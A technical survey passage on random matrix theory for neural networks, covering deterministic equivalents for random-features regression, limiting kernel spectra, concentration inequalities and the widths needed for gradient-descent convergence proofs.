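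A *deterministic equivalent* of Q is a nonrandom matrix Q̄ such that uᵀQv − uᵀQ̄v and tr(AQ)/n − tr(AQ̄)/n tend to zero for any fixed choice of vectors u and v of bounded length and matrices A of bounded operator norm. The difference Q − Q̄ need not be small in operator norm. In the proportional regime, (M + γI)^(−1), where M is the mean matrix, is not a deterministic equivalent of Q. In the example at m = 4n, the average of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of G is about 4/3, but the corresponding average for (M + γI)^(−1) tends to 1 as γ tends to zero.

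### The correct replacement for the resolvent

Louart, Liao and Couillet (2017), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, found the correct matrix for nonlinear features. They study the feature Gram matrix G for a fixed data set, as n, m and d grow at the same rate. The activation must be Lipschitz, and every weight must be the same Lipschitz function of an independent standard Gaussian, which allows Gaussian and uniform weights. The labels and the largest eigenvalue of the input Gram matrix must stay bounded. In the normalisation used here, the deterministic equivalent is

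Q̄ = (M/(1 + κ) + γI)^(−1),

where κ is the unique positive solution of the scalar equation

κ = (1/m) tr(MQ̄).

The operator norm of E[Q] − Q̄ is at most of order m^(−1/2 + ε) for any ε > 0. (Louart and colleagues divide the Gram matrix by n instead of m, which only rescales γ.)

The correction 1 + κ comes from removing one neuron at a time. Let s_r be the vector of neuron r's activations on all n inputs, so G is the average of the matrices s_r s_rᵀ. Let Q₋ be the resolvent without neuron r.

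1. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, yields Qs_r = Q₋s_r/(1 + s_rᵀQ₋s_r/m).
2. The vector s_r is independent of Q₋, so s_rᵀQ₋s_r/m is close to tr(MQ₋)/m. Removing one neuron barely changes this trace, so it is close to the same number κ for every neuron.
3. The product GQ is therefore approximately the average of s_r s_rᵀQ₋/(1 + κ), whose mean is close to M E[Q]/(1 + κ).
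4. By definition GQ + γQ = I. Taking means gives (M/(1 + κ) + γI) E[Q] ≈ I, which is the theorem.

The second step is the difficult one, because a neuron's activations on different inputs depend on the same weights. Older proofs for linear models use independent entries here. Louart and colleagues instead use the fact that s_r is a Lipschitz function of Gaussian variables, and prove that for any matrix A of operator norm at most 1,

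P(|s_rᵀAs_r/n − tr(MA)/n| > t) ≤ C exp(−cn min(t, t²)).

This is a version of the Hanson–Wright inequality for nonlinear features.

Q̄ can be rewritten as (1 + κ)(M + γ(1 + κ)I)^(−1), so apart from the factor 1 + κ, the random features at finite width behave like the infinitely wide network with a larger ridge parameter, γ(1 + κ). For M = I, m = 4n and γ = 0.1, the scalar equation gives κ = 0.285 and an effective ridge of 0.128. The training error depends on Q² = −dQ/dγ, which is approximated by −dQ̄/dγ. For labels with mean square 1, this gives an error of 0.0161, about twice the 0.0083 obtained from the mean matrix alone.

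The effective ridge can stay positive even when γ tends to zero. If m exceeds n and M is nonsingular, κ tends to n/(m − n) and the training error vanishes. (The paper gives the limit of κ as 0, which does not solve the equation, but its conclusion about the training error is correct.) If m is smaller than n, κ diverges, and Liao and Mahoney show that the effective ridge tends to the number θ for which

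Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + θ) = m,

where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of M. For M = I and half as many neurons as inputs, θ = 1.

### Predicted and measured error

Louart and colleagues tested the formulas on MNIST images of handwritten sevens and nines. They used 1,024 training images, 1,024 test images and 512 neurons with Gaussian weights, and averaged the errors over 100 draws of the weights. With half as many neurons as training images, G is singular, so its smallest eigenvalue has no positive lower bound. The predicted training and test errors nevertheless matched the measured ones over a range of γ for three Lipschitz activations. The match was slightly worse for activations that are discontinuous or not Lipschitz, which the theorem does not cover. Computing the predictions was 100 to 500 times faster than simulating the networks, so the formulas can help choose γ.

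The formula for the test error was still a conjecture in 2017. It is the sum of the error of the infinitely wide network with the effective ridge and a variance caused by the random weights. In *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023) derived a deterministic equivalent for the test error with both the training and test sets held fixed.

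As γ tends to zero, the predicted test error generally diverges at m = n and falls on either side, a pattern known as *double descent*. In the identity example, the smallest eigenvalue also reaches zero at m = n. Adding neurons can therefore worsen predictions near m = n, although a larger γ reduces the peak.

The formulas depend on the weight distribution through M, and M depends on more than the variance of the weights. Louart and colleagues showed this with the activation 1 − z²/2 and two classes of Gaussian inputs that differ only in their covariance. The network partly separated the classes with Gaussian weights and did much better with heavier-tailed ones. With weights of ±1 it failed completely, because the part of M that distinguishes the classes cancels. Adding neurons does not help, since the information is missing from the mean matrix itself.

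### Limiting spectra for random data and for many layers

The same theorem determines the distribution of the eigenvalues of G. In the limit it equals that of

M^(1/2) (ZᵀZ/m) M^(1/2),

where Z is an m × n matrix of independent standard Gaussians. The operation that turns the spectrum of M into this new spectrum is the *Marchenko–Pastur map*. It requires the spectrum of M, which depends on the data.

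In *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, Pennington and Worah (2017) make the inputs Gaussian as well and obtain an explicit quartic equation for the trace of the resolvent. They derive it by counting graphs to compute the average of tr G^k for every power k. For centred activations, the equation, and therefore the limiting spectrum, depends on σ only through the Gaussian averages E[σ²] and (E[σ'])². If E[σ'] = 0, the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, as if the features were independent.

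*Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) extended the theory to any fixed number of layers and to the tangent matrix. It assumes Gaussian weights and an activation with bounded first and second derivatives, E[σ] = 0 and E[σ²] = 1. The inputs can be deterministic but must be almost orthonormal, with pairwise inner products much smaller than n^(−1/4) and a Gram matrix of bounded operator norm.

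With b = E[σ'], each layer changes the spectrum in two stages. The nonlinearity first moves every eigenvalue λ to (1 − b²) + b²λ, which brings it closer to 1. The Marchenko–Pastur map with ratio n/m_l then spreads the eigenvalues out, where m_l is the width of layer l. If inputs have length 1, the average eigenvalue stays at 1, and the variance v_l of the eigenvalues follows

v_l = b⁴v_(l−1) + n/m_l.

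For tanh, scaled so that E[σ²] = 1, b⁴ is about 0.87. With orthonormal inputs and m = 4n in every layer, the variance is 0.25 after one layer and about 0.96 after five. Finite-width noise therefore accumulates over depth here too, but the ratio n/m controls it.

Fan and Wang show that the tangent matrix has the same limiting spectrum as a weighted sum of the feature matrices of all layers, the input Gram matrix, and a multiple of the identity. For nonlinear activations the identity term is positive, so the limiting spectrum is bounded away from zero. This does not prove that the smallest eigenvalue is positive, because the limiting spectrum gives only the fraction of eigenvalues in each range, and a single zero eigenvalue would not change it.

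Fan and Wang tested the predictions on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with five hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each. They first removed the ten strongest common directions from the images, since these make the inputs far from orthogonal. The predictions then closely matched the measured spectra of both matrices. Without this step, they still matched for the feature matrix but did not match for the tangent matrix.

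### When the width far exceeds the number of inputs

If n and m both grow but n/m tends to zero, G approaches M in operator norm. In the identity example, the eigenvalues of G − I lie approximately between −2√(n/m) and 2√(n/m). When we multiply them by √(m/n), their distribution tends to the *semicircle law*, which has density √(4 − x²)/(2π) between −2 and 2.

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices*, proved the corresponding result for nonlinear features. They assume Gaussian weights, almost orthonormal inputs and an activation with E[σ] = 0 and E[σ²] = 1 that is either smooth or made of two straight pieces. The eigenvalues of

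√(m/n) (G − M)

then have the same limiting distribution as those of M^(1/2)SM^(1/2), where S is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose spectrum follows the semicircle law. The factors M^(1/2) deform the semicircle. They also make the random error smaller in directions where M has small eigenvalues, the property that gave the matrix Chernoff bound its advantage. If b = 0, the limit is the plain semicircle for all data that meet the assumptions.

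Wang and Zhu also give a bound for finite n and m. For inputs of length 1 and an activation with Lipschitz constant Λ and E[σ] = 0,

‖G − M‖ ≤ CΛ²g (√(n/m) + n/m)

with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−2n), where g is the largest eigenvalue of the input Gram matrix and C is a universal constant. The semicircle result shows that the order √(n/m) is correct when g is bounded. It also shows that the Frobenius norm of the error is of order n/√m, larger by a factor of √n. The Frobenius norm bounds in the entrywise method are therefore of the right order.

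The hidden-weight part of the tangent matrix concentrates much faster than the feature part, with an error of order g²√(log n/m) for an activation with bounded slope. This is because its off-diagonal entries contain the factor x_i·x_j, which is small for almost orthogonal inputs. At the scale √(n/m), only the feature part still fluctuates, so the tangent matrix has the same deformed semicircle limit as the feature matrix.

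This difference matters for the smallest eigenvalue. Let μ_r be the r-th Hermite coefficient of the activation. When m is much larger than n, Wang and Zhu show that the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least the sum of μ_r² over r ≥ 4, up to errors that vanish in the limit. For the full tangent matrix, the terms of the sum become rμ_r², and m only has to be much larger than log n. This smaller width is consistent with the requirement that md be at least n, because d must be of order n or more when the inputs have length 1 and g is bounded.

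In this wide regime, κ tends to zero for any fixed γ > 0, and regression on the random features has asymptotically the same training and test error as regression with M. However, when the inputs are almost orthogonal, M is close to b² times the input Gram matrix plus a multiple of the identity, so the predictor can learn only the linear part of the target function.

### Deviations of spectral statistics at finite size

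Limiting spectra do not give the probability that a particular network deviates from them. Adamczak (2025), in *Concentration of measure for non-linear random matrices with applications to neural networks*, bounds this probability for networks with several layers. Let Z be the matrix of the last hidden layer's activations, divided by the square root of that layer's width, so that the feature Gram matrix is ZᵀZ. The singular values s_1, …, s_n of Z are the square roots of the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ. For a function f with Lipschitz constant 1, the statistic of interest is

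S_f(Z) = f(s_1) + … + f(s_n).

The key step compares two activation matrices Z and Z', with singular values s_i and s'_i in decreasing order:

|S_f(Z) − S_f(Z')| ≤ Σ_i |s_i − s'_i| ≤ √n (Σ_i (s_i − s'_i)²)^(1/2) ≤ √n ‖Z − Z'‖_F.

The first inequality uses the Lipschitz property of f, the second is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the third is Hoffman–Wielandt, which bounds the sum of the squared changes in the singular values by the squared Frobenius norm of the change in the matrix. S_f is therefore √n-Lipschitz in Z, and the average S_f/n is (1/√n)-Lipschitz, so the average becomes less sensitive to Z as inputs are added.

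The rest of the proof controls how Z depends on the weights. This dependence is not globally Lipschitz, because a change in one layer's weights is multiplied by the activations below that layer and the weights above it. Adamczak shows by induction over the layers that these factors, divided by the square root of the width, stay bounded for typical weights.

The main theorem makes the following assumptions.

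- Every 1-Lipschitz function of the data, weights and biases, taken together, has Gaussian-type tails. The data and weights have mean zero, and so do the biases if the activations are unbounded.
- Every activation is Lipschitz. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all qualify.
- The number of inputs is at most a constant times the width of each layer, and no layer is wider than a constant times the next.

For a network of depth L, the theorem then gives

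P(|S_f/n − E S_f/n| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−cn min(ε², ε^(2/L))),

where c depends on the depth and on the constants in the assumptions, but not on n. If the last hidden layer has a bounded activation, the exponent is simply −cnε².

The weights need not be independent, since the assumption on tails also holds for random orthogonal weight matrices and for networks that reuse one Gaussian matrix in several layers. If the layers are independent, the theorem does not need the condition comparing the widths of successive layers. The condition on the number of inputs remains, and wide layers cannot compensate for a narrow one. In one of Adamczak's examples, a layer with a single neuron makes the variance of a 1-Lipschitz function of Z grow in proportion to n, even though a wide layer follows.

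The bound improves for networks with independent layers, no biases, odd activations such as tanh, and weights whose distribution is symmetric about zero. The activations then have no common mean, and the operator norm of Z stays bounded, whereas for ReLU it grows like √n. If the input dimension is also proportional to n, the probability of a deviation of ε is at most

2 exp(−c min(n²ε², n^(1 + 1/L) ε^(2/L))).

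Typical deviations of the average are then of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, as in the identity example. Adamczak also shows that the expected Wasserstein distance between the eigenvalue distribution of ZᵀZ and its expectation is at most of order n^(−2/3). This distance is the average distance the eigenvalues must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Averages over n eigenvalues still constrain the smallest one only weakly. But each singular value is a 1-Lipschitz function of Z, so under these stronger assumptions the smallest singular value deviates from its mean by only about 1/√n. The inequality does not give that mean, so proving that it is positive requires a separate lower bound, such as Wang and Zhu's for one hidden layer or the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues for deep networks with a single wide layer.

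## From a well-conditioned start to zero training loss

The bounds so far apply only to the untrained network. A convergence proof must also show that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays bounded away from zero during training. With one hidden layer, this step takes only a few lines, but most versions need far more neurons than concentration does.

### The proof for one hidden layer

Suppose that we train only the hidden weights, the output weights are ±1 and the inputs have length 1. The activation's slope is at most 1 and changes by at most |z − z'| between points z and z', as it does for tanh. The neurons come in pairs with opposite output weights, so the untrained network outputs zero and the initial residual r(0) is −y, where y is the vector of labels. We now index neurons by k, since r denotes the residual. The proof for gradient flow has four steps.

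1. *Start.* If the width m is large enough for concentration, the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least 3λ₀/4 before training.
2. *Decay.* As long as that eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2, the equation r' = −Kr gives |r(s)| ≤ e^(−λ₀s/2) |r(0)| at time s.
3. *Movement.* Each input i pushes the weight vector w_k with a force of at most |r_i|/√m, so w_k moves at a speed of at most √(n/m) |r(s)|. Integrating the exponential shows that no neuron ever moves farther than D = 2√n |r(0)|/(λ₀√m).
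4. *Drift.* If no neuron moves farther than D, every slope changes by at most D and every entry of K by at most 2D. The operator norm of the change is then at most 2nD, which is below λ₀/4 if m > 256 n³|y|²/λ₀⁴.

The distance D shrinks as the width m grows because each neuron's contribution to the output is only of order 1/√m. A wide network can fit the labels by moving many neurons very slightly.

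Step 2 assumes that K has barely changed, and step 4 derives this from the decay in step 2. A *first-exit argument* removes this circularity. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of K falls to λ₀/2, and let T be the first time this happens. The eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2 until T, so steps 2 and 3 hold up to then and no neuron has moved as far as D by time T. By step 4, K has changed by less than λ₀/4, so its smallest eigenvalue at time T is still above λ₀/2. This contradicts the definition of T, so the eigenvalue never falls to λ₀/2 and the error keeps decaying forever.

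The first-exit argument needs K to change continuously, so that it cannot jump from a safe value to an unsafe one. With ReLU, K jumps whenever a neuron switches between active and inactive. The weights still move continuously, so T is instead the first time some weight vector has moved a fixed distance.

Ordinary gradient descent takes steps of a finite size η, so induction over the steps replaces the first-exit argument. Each step lowers the squared error by at least about ηλ₀|r|², but overshooting can add back at most about η²n²|r|², because no eigenvalue of K exceeds n. A step size of order λ₀/n² keeps the overshoot small enough that the error still falls. As Arora and colleagues restate the theorem of Du and colleagues, each step then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. Reaching an error of ε takes of order n²λ₀^(−2) log(1/ε) steps. For 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with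 λ₀ about 1/4, this is 16 million times log(1/ε) steps, ignoring constants.

### What the drift step costs

If the labels have typical size 1, |y|² is about n and the drift condition requires a width of order n⁴/λ₀⁴. Up to logarithms, the width required for concentration of the initial matrix is n²/λ₀² by the entrywise bound and only n/λ₀ by the matrix Chernoff bound. The drift condition already requires the square of the entrywise width, so a sharper concentration inequality hardly affects the total width required.

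ReLU requires a different version of step 4, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. A neuron that moves by at most R can switch between active and inactive on input x_i only if |w_k·x_i| was at most R at the start. Since w_k·x_i is initially a standard Gaussian, this has probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. The number of neurons that meet this condition depends only on the initial weights, so a bound on it covers every training path that keeps each neuron within distance R of its starting point.

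Du and colleagues add up the expected changes of all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, K then changes by less than λ₀/4 as long as R is at most a constant times δλ₀/n². Markov's inequality also bounds |r(0)|² by a constant times n/δ. Setting the movement D equal to the allowed distance R gives

√m ≈ (√n · √(n/δ)/λ₀) · n²/(δλ₀) = n³/(λ₀²δ^(3/2)),

which is their width n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). It does not depend on the final accuracy. Earlier in 2018, Li and Liang had also used the fact that most neurons never switch, but their width grew as the target error shrank, so it gave no finite network a guarantee of reaching zero.

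The width also depends on the scale of the initial weights. If their standard deviation is κ instead of 1, Arora and colleagues give the width as n⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³). Shorter weight vectors start closer to their switching points, so the same movement switches about 1/κ times as many neurons.

Song and Yang use the independence of the neurons to bound the fraction that switch between active and inactive on each input. Every entry then changes by at most order R and the Frobenius norm by at most order nR, so R can be as large as λ₀/n instead of δλ₀/n². This gives their required width of n⁴/λ₀⁴. Two conditions on the data lower the power of n further. As before, α bounds the distance of a single neuron's contribution from its mean, and the second condition is that |x_i·x_j| is at most θ/√n for distinct inputs. Up to logarithms, the required width is n³α/λ₀⁴ using α alone and n²α(α + θ²)/λ₀⁴ using both.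 The second width is quadratic in n only if α and θ stay bounded. For the 1,000 random inputs, α is at most about 4 and θ is about 5, so the second width is roughly 10,000 times smaller than n⁴/λ₀⁴.

In the running example of two inputs at 60 degrees, with ReLU, paired neurons and labels 1 and −1, the distance D is 12/√m. Each entry of K changes by at most about 0.8D, and the allowed change in K is λ₀/4 = 1/12, so the drift step requires about 53,000 neurons. The entrywise bound requires 3,686 neurons to bring the initial matrix within λ₀/4 of its mean. The drift step therefore requires more neurons than concentration even for two inputs, and the gap widens quickly as n grows.

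### Measuring the movement of all the weights together

Step 3 is wasteful because it lets every neuron move at top speed throughout training. A bound on the total movement is much sharper. Collect the hidden weights in one vector, and let J be the n × md matrix whose rows are the gradients of the n outputs, so that K = JJᵀ. The weight vector moves at speed |Jᵀr|, while |r| falls at the rate |Jᵀr|²/|r|. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ, |Jᵀr| is at least √λ |r|, so |r| falls at least √λ times as fast as the weights move. The whole path therefore has length at most

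|r(0)|/√λ,

whatever the width.

For the smooth activation of the four-step proof, moving the weights by a total distance P changes J by at most P√(g/m) in operator norm, where g is the largest eigenvalue of the input Gram matrix. The smallest singular value of J is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of K, and it can fall by no more than the change in J. Keeping the eigenvalue above λ₀/2 after a start at 3λ₀/4 then takes about

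80 g|y|²/λ₀²

neurons. For the least favourable data, g = n and the width is of order n²/λ₀² instead of n⁴/λ₀⁴.

The main theorem of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi for smooth activations has this form, with an explicit lower bound in place of λ₀. They train only the hidden weights and scale the output weights to the size of the labels. For n inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere in dimension d, with n between d and a constant times d², g is of order n/d and the eigenvalue bound is of constant order. The condition becomes md ≥ Cn², where md is the number of trained weights. Gradient descent then takes on the order of (n/d) log(1/ε) steps, because the permitted step size depends on g rather than n².

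For ReLU, the same data require a width of order n⁴/d³. The total movement P no longer directly controls the change in J, because a tiny movement can switch a neuron's slope. At most P²/R² neurons move farther than a distance R, and the others switch only if they started within R of a switching point. With the best choice of R, the fraction of neurons that switch is of order (P²/m)^(1/3), which shrinks slowly as the width m grows. For 10,000 inputs in dimension 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the smooth network needs 100,000 neurons and the ReLU network needs 10 million.

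Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out a gap between their theory and their experiments, in which networks fitted the data once the number of weights exceeded the number of inputs by a constant factor. The failure probability in their guarantee is at least of order 1/n, so extra width cannot make it arbitrarily small.

As the network widens, its function becomes less curved, so J changes less and less while the total movement of the weights stays bounded. The matrix of the function's second derivatives with respect to the weights has spectral norm of order 1/√m. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* proves that this norm vanishes with growing width for smooth networks with almost any wiring between neurons, where width means the smallest number of inputs to any neuron beyond the first layer. The result holds throughout a ball of fixed radius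 around the initial weights. It still holds if a few neurons have few inputs, but not if the output has a nonlinear activation. In a test on two classes of small images, the largest relative change in the tangent matrix during training fell with width at close to the predicted rate.

This argument depends on the choice of distance. Zhu shows that if distance means the largest movement of any single neuron, the second derivatives are of order √m. Within a ball of radius 1, all m neurons can then move by 1 in a coordinated way, which hardly resembles training. A Taylor expansion in that norm gives a useless error bound of order √m, although the network may still be nearly linear along the path it takes during training.

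### A machine-checked version

In November 2026, Zhu published a proof of the whole argument that the proof assistant Lean has checked, from matrix concentration to the exponential decay of the error. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer in which both layers of weights train. It makes these assumptions:

- The activation is bounded, and its slope is bounded and Lipschitz. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but ReLU does not.
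- The neurons come in pairs, as above, and each pair draws its hidden weights and bias independently from a common distribution. Biases do not train.
- The loss is the squared error, the output has the factor 1/√m, and the inputs have bounded length.
- The smallest eigenvalue of the mean matrix is at least λ₀ > 0, and the width satisfies one explicit condition for concentration and one for drift.

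Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gradient flow exists for all time, is unique and satisfies |r(s)|² ≤ |y|²e^(−λ₀s/2). Informal proofs usually assume existence and uniqueness. The theorem holds for any labels, which enter only through |y|. Lean has not checked that λ₀ is positive for any particular distribution of weights, so that part still relies on informal proofs.

For tanh and inputs of length 1, the drift condition works out as

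m > 672² n³|y|²/λ₀⁴.

Zhu evaluated both conditions for δ = 0.01 and |y|² = n, at the median and the minimum of ten numerically computed values of λ₀.

| | 16 inputs, d = 8 | 32 inputs, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed for concentration | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Neurons needed for drift | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The drift condition therefore requires more than ten million times as many neurons as the concentration condition, and the network for 16 inputs has over 2 × 10¹⁶ weights. Loose constants explain only part of this, since the drift condition would still require 6 to 12 billion neurons without the factor 672². At the required width, the bound on each neuron's movement is about 0.00006, while a typical hidden weight vector has length 2.8.

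Most of the excess comes from bounding the neurons one at a time. If only the hidden weights train, with λ₀ = 0.05, g = 5 and |y|² = 16, the path-length bound requires about 2.6 million neurons. Zhu has formalised a bound on the linearisation error in Euclidean distance, but it assumes that the error decays, and Zhu has not yet combined it with the main theorem.

The last step to be proved was the bound on each neuron's movement, which completes the argument. The version Zhu submitted for review assumed this bound, and a full first-exit argument now proves it. Zhu produced the Lean code, about 76,600 lines in 215 files, with AI assistance under human supervision. Lean has checked every theorem, so their correctness does not depend on who or what wrote the proofs. It has not checked the numbers in the table because they use numerical estimates of λ₀.

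### Biases and standard initialisation

Jentzen and Kröger bring the ReLU proof closer to common practice. Their theorem allows several outputs and, as before, any continuous piecewise linear activation that is not a single straight line. They use He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, with variance 2/d for the hidden weights and 2/m for the output weights. Gradient descent trains everything except the output weights. At a kink in the activation, it uses the slope on the left, as standard software can also do.

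The inputs must be distinct, with every coordinate between 1/C and C for some constant C, and the labels must be bounded. (A more general version only requires that the lengths of the inputs stay away from zero.) If the width is at least

n⁷/(Λδ⁴ min(λ, λ⁵))

and the step size η is at most Λδ² min(λ, 1/λ)/n, then with probability at least 1 − δ every step multiplies the bound on the mean squared error by 1 − ηλ/n. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their mean matrix, and Λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that does not depend on n, δ or λ.

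The power n⁷ is partly a simplification. A sharper version requires a width of (n⁶/(tΛδ³ min(λ, λ⁴)))^(1+t) for any small t > 0, which is almost the original width of Du and colleagues. The theorem therefore covers a wider range of networks and data with almost no increase in the order of the width. However, n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 inputs.

### Sufficient widths since 2018

According to a comparison of convergence proofs by Tsipory and colleagues, the first results for deep networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few inputs, required widths of n²⁴ (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song) and n¹⁷ (Zou and Gu). Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) reduced this to n² for full gradient descent on deep networks with one wide layer followed by narrowing layers. Quynh Nguyen (2021) then proved that deep ReLU networks converge at a width linear in n with a suitable initialisation.

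For networks with one hidden layer, the proof by Chaehwan Song and colleagues (2021) requires on the order of n^(5/3)/d neurons, or n^(3/2)/d if the output weights are bounded. Montanari and Zhong's proof (2022) requires only about n/d neurons, so the number of weights is nearly linear in n. It assumes random inputs on a sphere and multiplies the network's output by a large factor, which keeps the network close to its linear approximation.

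The table omits constants, most logarithms and the dependence on depth.

| Year | Result | Network | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Du and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) |
| 2019 | Song and Yang | ReLU, one hidden layer | n⁴/λ₀⁴ |
| 2019 | Song and Yang, with bounds α and θ on the data | ReLU, one hidden layer | n²α(α + θ²)/λ₀⁴ |
| 2019 | Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, random inputs | smooth, one hidden layer | n²/d |
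| 2019 | Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, random inputs | ReLU, one hidden layer | n⁴/d³ |
| 2020 | Nguyen and Mondelli | deep, one wide layer | n² |
| 2021 | Chaehwan Song and colleagues | smooth, one hidden layer | n^(5/3)/d |
| 2021 | Quynh Nguyen | ReLU, deep | n |
| 2022 | Montanari and Zhong, random inputs | one hidden layer, large output scale | n/d |
| 2026 | Jentzen and Kröger | piecewise linear with biases, one hidden layer | n⁷/(λ⁵δ⁴) |
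| 2026 | Tsipory and colleagues, noisy training to a small loss | smooth, one hidden layer / deep | n² / n³ |
| 2026 | Zhu | smooth, one hidden layer | n³\|y\|²/λ₀⁴ |

The rows are not directly comparable, because λ₀ stands for different eigenvalues in different rows and several results absorb it into a constant. For the two inputs at 60 degrees, Du and colleagues' λ₀ is 1/3, while Jentzen and Kröger's λ is 1 because their matrix includes the biases and an extra factor of 2.

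For random inputs in high dimension, we can treat the eigenvalue λ₀ as a constant. For random inputs on the sphere in three dimensions, however, λ₀ is at most of order 1/n, so the width n⁶/λ₀⁴ is at least of order n¹⁰.

*Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) makes this dependence explicit for ReLU. It shows that λ₀ is at least q^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, where q is the separation between the inputs. With this bound, the width that Du and colleagues require becomes n⁶/(q⁶δ³), again up to logarithmic factors, so halving the separation multiplies the width by 64.

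For one hidden layer with trained hidden weights, a proof of this kind requires md to be at least n, because otherwise the tangent matrix is singular. In 2019, Song and Yang posed the open problem of whether ReLU networks converge once md exceeds n by logarithmic and data-dependent factors. Montanari and Zhong's result has the right order in n and d, but only for random inputs and a large output scale.

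### Training with noise

All these proofs keep the weights close to their starting point. Tsipory and colleagues (October 2026) controlled the tangent matrix without this restriction by adding noise to training. Their *Langevin dynamics* combine gradient flow on the loss ℓ with Gaussian noise and *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero. The inverse temperature β sets the strength of the noise and the weight decay, which both weaken as β grows.

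The weight decay is matched to the initialisation. Without data, the noise would spread the weights out exactly as fast as the decay pulled them in, so the weights would keep their initial Gaussian distribution. Each weight would move far from its starting value, but the network at any given time would still be a random draw from that distribution, with a tangent matrix as well conditioned as at the start. With data, the dynamics have a stationary distribution whose density is proportional to the initial density times e^(−βℓ).

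The main lemma limits how much training can change the distribution. Let E₀ and E_s denote averages over the weights at the start and at time s. For any function φ of the weights that is never negative, and any p > 1,

E_s φ ≤ (E₀ e^(2(p−1)βℓ))^(1/(2p)) · (E₀ φ^(p/(p−1)))^((p−1)/p).

The right-hand side involves only the untrained network. Such results are called change-of-measure inequalities because they bound an average under one distribution by averages under another.

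The case p = 2 shows why the lemma holds. By a version of the second law of thermodynamics, the distribution of such a process never moves away from the stationary one. One measure of the distance is the mean square, under the stationary distribution, of the ratio between the current density and the stationary density. At the start this equals Z E₀e^(βℓ), where Z = E₀e^(−βℓ), and it cannot increase later. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E_s φ is at most the square root of this number times the square root of the stationary mean of φ². That mean is at most E₀φ²/Z. The factors of Z cancel, which leaves

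E_s φ ≤ (E₀e^(βℓ) · E₀φ²)^(1/2),

and this is never larger than the bound in the lemma.

Let φ be 1 if the smallest eigenvalue of K is below a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the probability of a bad matrix. For large β, p = 2 is useless because e^(βℓ) is too large. Choosing p − 1 of order 1/β keeps the first factor of the lemma bounded, but the second factor becomes the initial probability raised to a power of order 1/β. With β = 1,000 and a power of exactly 1/β, an initial probability of one in a million gives a nearly useless bound of 0.99. For the bound to keep the later probability below 1%, the initial probability would have to be below 10^(−2,000).

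This is why Tsipory and colleagues needed their exponentially small failure probability at initialisation. With λ₁, the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's mean feature matrix, their condition for networks of fixed depth is a width of order

β (n/λ₁) log(n/λ₁),

up to a further factor of log β, with β at least of order n/λ₁. The activation must be smooth and bounded, with value 0 at 0, and the labels must be bounded. In the common convention without explicit factors of 1/√m, the expected loss then approaches a floor ℓ_∞ exponentially, at a rate of order λ₁m/n. The rate does not depend on the noise. In many earlier analyses of Langevin dynamics, convergence slows exponentially as β grows.

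The floor is positive because the noise never stops. If λ₁ is treated as a constant, it is of order

β e^(−cm/(βn log n)) + n/β

for one hidden layer, and n²/β replaces n/β in deep networks. A small loss therefore requires β of order n and a width of order n² with one hidden layer, or β of order n² and a width of order n³ in deep networks, up to logarithms. For 1,000 inputs and a floor of about 0.01 with one hidden layer, β is about 100,000 and the width at least 100 million, before constants and logarithms.

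Some limit of this kind on the noise is unavoidable. An earlier theorem by Harel and colleagues bounds the gap between test loss and training loss by a quantity that vanishes when β grows more slowly than n. If training could also reach a small loss at that noise level for arbitrary labels, a network could predict purely random labels on new inputs, which is impossible.

For networks with one hidden layer, switching off the noise removes the floor on the loss. Tsipory and colleagues prove that if the noisy phase stops at a suitable fixed time and is followed by ordinary gradient flow, the loss goes to zero with a probability that tends to 1 under suitable scaling. In the common convention, this result holds with β of order n and a width of order n², up to logarithmic factors, if d is much smaller than √n. The analysis of the final phase again relies on the weights staying close to where they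 start, but this starting point is the end of the noisy phase and may be far from the initial weights.

The method does not extend to the *mean-field* convention, which divides the output by another factor of √m and lets individual neurons move much more. No width works under this convention, because the weight-decay term in the floor requires β to be at least of order nm, while controlling the matrix still requires m to be at least of order βn.

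To see how far the weights move, Tsipory and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer at β = 10n, 50n and 100n, and without noise. Throughout training, they measured the cosine distance between the Jacobian J, the matrix of all gradients, and its initial value. With noise, J turned substantially away from its initial direction, so these networks were not in the lazy regime. The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as predicted, and the smallest eigenvalue of the feature Gram matrix stayed away from zero throughout. However, the change in J is weak evidence that the network learns useful features, because the noise and weight decay would turn it in much the same way without any data.

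## What the initial matrix predicts about the trained network

If the tangent Gram matrix K barely changes during training, the error evolves linearly, and the initial K, the labels and the step size determine its course. Because the initial K concentrates around its mean M, M can replace K in this calculation, which gives the same predictions before the weights are drawn.

### How fast each part of the error decays

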